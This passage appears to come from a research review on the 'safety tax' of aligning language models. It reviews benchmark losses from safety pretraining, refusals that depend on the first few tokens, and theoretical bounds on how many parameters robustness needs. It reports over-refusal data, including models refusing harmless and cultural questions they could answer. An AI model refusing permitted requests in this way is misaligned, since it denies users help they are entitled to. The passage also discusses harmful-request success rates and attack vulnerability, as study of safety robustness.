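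| Behavior | α | Computing needed at 72B, relative to 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Giving truthful answers | −0.05 | 0.8 times |
| Stating safer dispositions | 0.48 | 11 times |
| Not flattering the user | 0.89 | 83 times |

The flattery result is too uncertain to tell whether α is below 1. If compute per training example grows in proportion to model size, all three exponents mean that larger models need fewer examples. At α = 0.48, the largest model would need about a thirteenth as many as the smallest. This suggests that larger models have less to learn, but Canale measured training effort rather than lost capability.

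In other comparisons, the training method matters more than size. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) defines its safety tax as the extra refusals on sensitive cultural questions. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9 percent of these questions and 12.4 percent of harmless ones. Across 17 models, the correlation between size and this tax was only 0.17, well within chance. In two model families, the tax rose with each further stage of post-training. On some questions, a model refused even though its internal probabilities matched people's answers, so it still had the relevant knowledge.

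In a rough comparison of reasoning models, training on the same refusal data lowered the MATH-500 score of Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model by 43 points and that of Xie and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model by 71. The smaller model's larger loss is consistent with safety training taking up capacity, but limited capacity can't have been the main cause, because rewording the data and using low-rank updates almost eliminated that loss.

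A model with too little capacity might also keep its general abilities but learn safety poorly, which a benchmark of general ability would not detect. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that safety generally improves with model size, with smaller gains above about 4 billion parameters, and suggests that smaller models may lack the capacity to generalize safety principles. *EASE* (2025) also treats limited capacity as an obstacle when small models learn to reason about safety, and uses a stronger model to teach them.

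### Models pretrained with and without safety data

The most direct comparisons use models of equal size whose pretraining data differ. Safety data then compete with the other data for capacity from the start, before what the model stores is settled. The competition should be strong. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 6.9 billion parameters can store about 25 billion bits. If each token in a 550-billion-token training set contained just one bit of new information, the set would contain 22 times what the model could store.

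Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Safety Pretraining*, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for safety and then changed the pretraining data in steps. They first kept only the safest text, then added less safe text rewritten in an educational style, and finally added refusals and moral lessons based on the most harmful text. To test how durable the safety was, they gave every model the same instruction and safety training, fine-tuned each one on harmless mathematics problems, and measured how many harmful requests succeeded. All figures are percentages.

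| Pretraining data | Average of nine tests | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 42.8 | 35.2 | 7.0 | 27.4 | 38.8 |
| Safest text only | 42.7 | 34.6 | 5.7 | 27.1 | 43.8 |
| With rewritten text | 43.5 | 33.0 | 7.7 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| With refusals and moral lessons too | 42.9 | 33.3 | 4.7 | 28.8 | 20.0 |

The final mixture roughly halved the success rate of harmful requests and left the average score unchanged. TriviaQA is the most relevant test, because a model short of capacity should lose facts. The TriviaQA score fell by 1.9 points overall, but the drop appeared before the researchers added refusals and moral lessons, and adding them raised the score slightly. The model may have lost facts because they were less common in the rewritten text.

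GSM8K is the main exception. Its score fell by 3 points, or about 40 of the test's 1,319 problems, when the researchers added refusals and moral lessons. The choice of problems probably doesn't explain a drop that large, but ordinary variation between training runs could. Some of the other tests could hardly detect a loss in a model this small. On MMLU, for example, guessing would score 25 percent.

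Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared models with 6.9 billion parameters. They generated documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers intend. They added these to ordinary pretraining data, either throughout training or only near the end. All the models then received the same post-training, which included safety examples. Their scores, in percent, were:

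| Alignment documents | Average of seven tests | MMLU | PopQA | ARC Easy | PIQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 53 | 11 | 85 | 66 | 35 |
| Throughout, 5.5 billion tokens | 45 | 51 | 10 | 74 | 55 | 30 |
| Last tenth of training, 0.5 billion tokens | 47 | 47 | 11 | 83 | 58 | 37 |
| Short extra stage at the end, 0.5 billion tokens | 47 | 47 | 10 | 83 | 63 | 36 |

The benefit was large. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained without these documents chose the misaligned action in 34 percent of test scenarios, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on them throughout. Tice and colleagues call the average loss of 2 to 4 points minimal, but some of the individual losses are not small. PIQA, a test of physical common sense, has two options per question, so a fall from 66 to 55 percent removes most of the model's advantage over guessing.

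The losses don't look like displaced knowledge. PopQA, which tests recall of facts, hardly changed. The model trained on alignment documents throughout had about ten times as many to store as the other two, yet it lost 2 points on MMLU while they lost 6. Tice and colleagues suggest the original data were heavily tuned to several of these tests, so adding almost anything else might lower the scores. They also changed the data order for the model trained on alignment documents throughout, and could not afford to repeat the runs.

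They also trained a model on an equal number of documents about misaligned AI, which would make a good control. If it lost as much capability as the aligned model, the loss would come from adding synthetic documents about AI, regardless of the behavior those documents taught. Their main comparison of capabilities omits this model.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model kept its average score while the 6.9-billion-parameter models lost a few points, contrary to the prediction that smaller models would lose more. But the two experiments used different data, tests and safety goals, so they are only weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

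### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In all these results, safety may seem to take up little capacity only because current models learn an easy version of it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and aligned versions of Gemma and Llama 2 and found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. This may be enough in ordinary use. A base model can already continue an opening apology as a refusal, so training has to change little except the opening. A model that could also recognize and stop a harmful answer halfway through might need to learn much more.

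Later work shows that safety training can affect later parts of a reply without a larger model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents preference data in stages and measures how strongly training suppresses each token of 200 unsafe replies. Averaged over three models, suppression at tokens 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with staged training. This measurement doesn't show whether the additional suppression lowered other abilities.

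The extra depth may not require many new features. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. The signal is easiest to read when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Models therefore seem to represent harm well beyond the first few tokens, even when they don't refuse. Training could deepen refusal by linking this signal to it at more points in the reply, which would probably take much less capacity than learning to detect harm again.

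The results of Maini and colleagues also suggest that safety can be made more durable without much loss of general ability. After the shared safety training, all their models complied with almost no harmful requests. They differed only after further training on mathematics, when the model with the full safety mixture complied about half as often as the one pretrained on ordinary text. If its safety took up more capacity, the effect was too small to lower the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It still complied with 20 percent of harmful requests, so this is far from a test of fully robust safety.

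### Why robustness could need more parameters

There is a theoretical reason to expect robust behavior to be expensive. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly can take far more parameters than just fitting them. A function is smooth in this sense if a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output. Its Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), is the largest change in output per unit of change in input. For n noisy examples with d dimensions each, any model f with p parameters that fits the examples more closely than the noise allows must have

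Lip(f) ≥ Ω̃((ε/σ)√(nd/p))

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and ε is how far the model's average squared error falls below σ². Ω̃ means the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof relies on the fact that, in the kind of data the theorem covers, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. The chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant L fits n noisy labels is therefore only about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². This means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

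With 10,000 examples of 100 dimensions each, about 10,000 parameters can be enough to fit the data, but the Lipschitz constant must then be at least about 10. Lowering that minimum to 5 takes about 40,000 parameters, and lowering it to 1 takes about a million, which is the number of examples times the number of dimensions.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their theorem with published experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Networks trained to resist small changes to the images became accurate at somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The theorem suggests 1 to 10 million, if the images effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions. They call this comparison highly speculative.

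It is even less certain how the theorem applies to language models, for several reasons:

- Text consists of separate tokens, so there is no obvious equivalent of a slightly changed pixel. A robust refusal should survive a complete rewording, which could move the activations a long way.
- The factor d depends on how the data are distributed. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extends the theorem to a wider class of distributions, but nobody has shown that text belongs to it. For arbitrary data within a bounded region, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, could prove only a limit of order √(n/p), which doesn't require the extra factor of d.
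- The theorem applies only to models that fit some of the noise in their training data. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early can avoid this.

The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of n and d. Suppose a developer wants a model's refusal decision to vary smoothly across a million labeled requests. With 4,096 dimensions, nd is about 4 billion parameters, or half of an 8-billion-parameter model. If the requests effectively vary along only 100 dimensions, nd is 100 million, or about 1 percent of the model. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that robust safety takes as little capacity as ordinary refusal, but it can't yet give a useful estimate of how much capacity robust safety needs.

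Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites a type of network that stays fragile however large it gets. In practice, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and safety in open models, and the larger models were more vulnerable to attacks in most model families.

Robust training lowered image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea of a safety tax to that result. Canale reanalyzed experiments on Pythia language models trained as classifiers. The compute needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10 percent grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. That is a smaller share of the larger model's pretraining compute, but the analysis doesn't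 measure what the classifiers lost in exchange for robustness. A direct test would train models of several sizes to the same level of robustness and compare their losses on obscure facts.

### What to expect in larger models

Based on these results, ordinary refusal should take up too little capacity to detect in models larger than those tested here. The safety data in Wang and colleagues' experiment could fill about 0.1 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model's storage, but only about 0.0007 percent of a trillion-parameter model's. Interference from chance overlaps should also shrink, because Young's packing term m′/d falls as models get wider.

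Drops in performance caused by the training method don't necessarily shrink as models grow, because a very large model can still refuse harmless questions or learn to give short answers. So if a trillion-parameter model scores lower after safety training, the training method is a more likely cause than a lack of capacity.

The prediction is much less certain for robust safety, because the number of situations a model has to handle safely may grow with its abilities. If that number grows in proportion to the number of parameters, safety will take up the same share of the model at every size.

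A fast-growing cost could also be hard to notice in small models. Canale proves that when a total cost is the sum of several parts growing at different rates, a trend fitted to small models underestimates the cost in large ones. For example, if the cost in a model with N billion parameters is 10√N + 0.1N^1.5, the second part is 1 percent of the total at 1 billion parameters and 9 percent at 10 billion. A trend fitted to those two sizes would predict a cost of about 410 at a trillion parameters, when the true cost is about 3,500.
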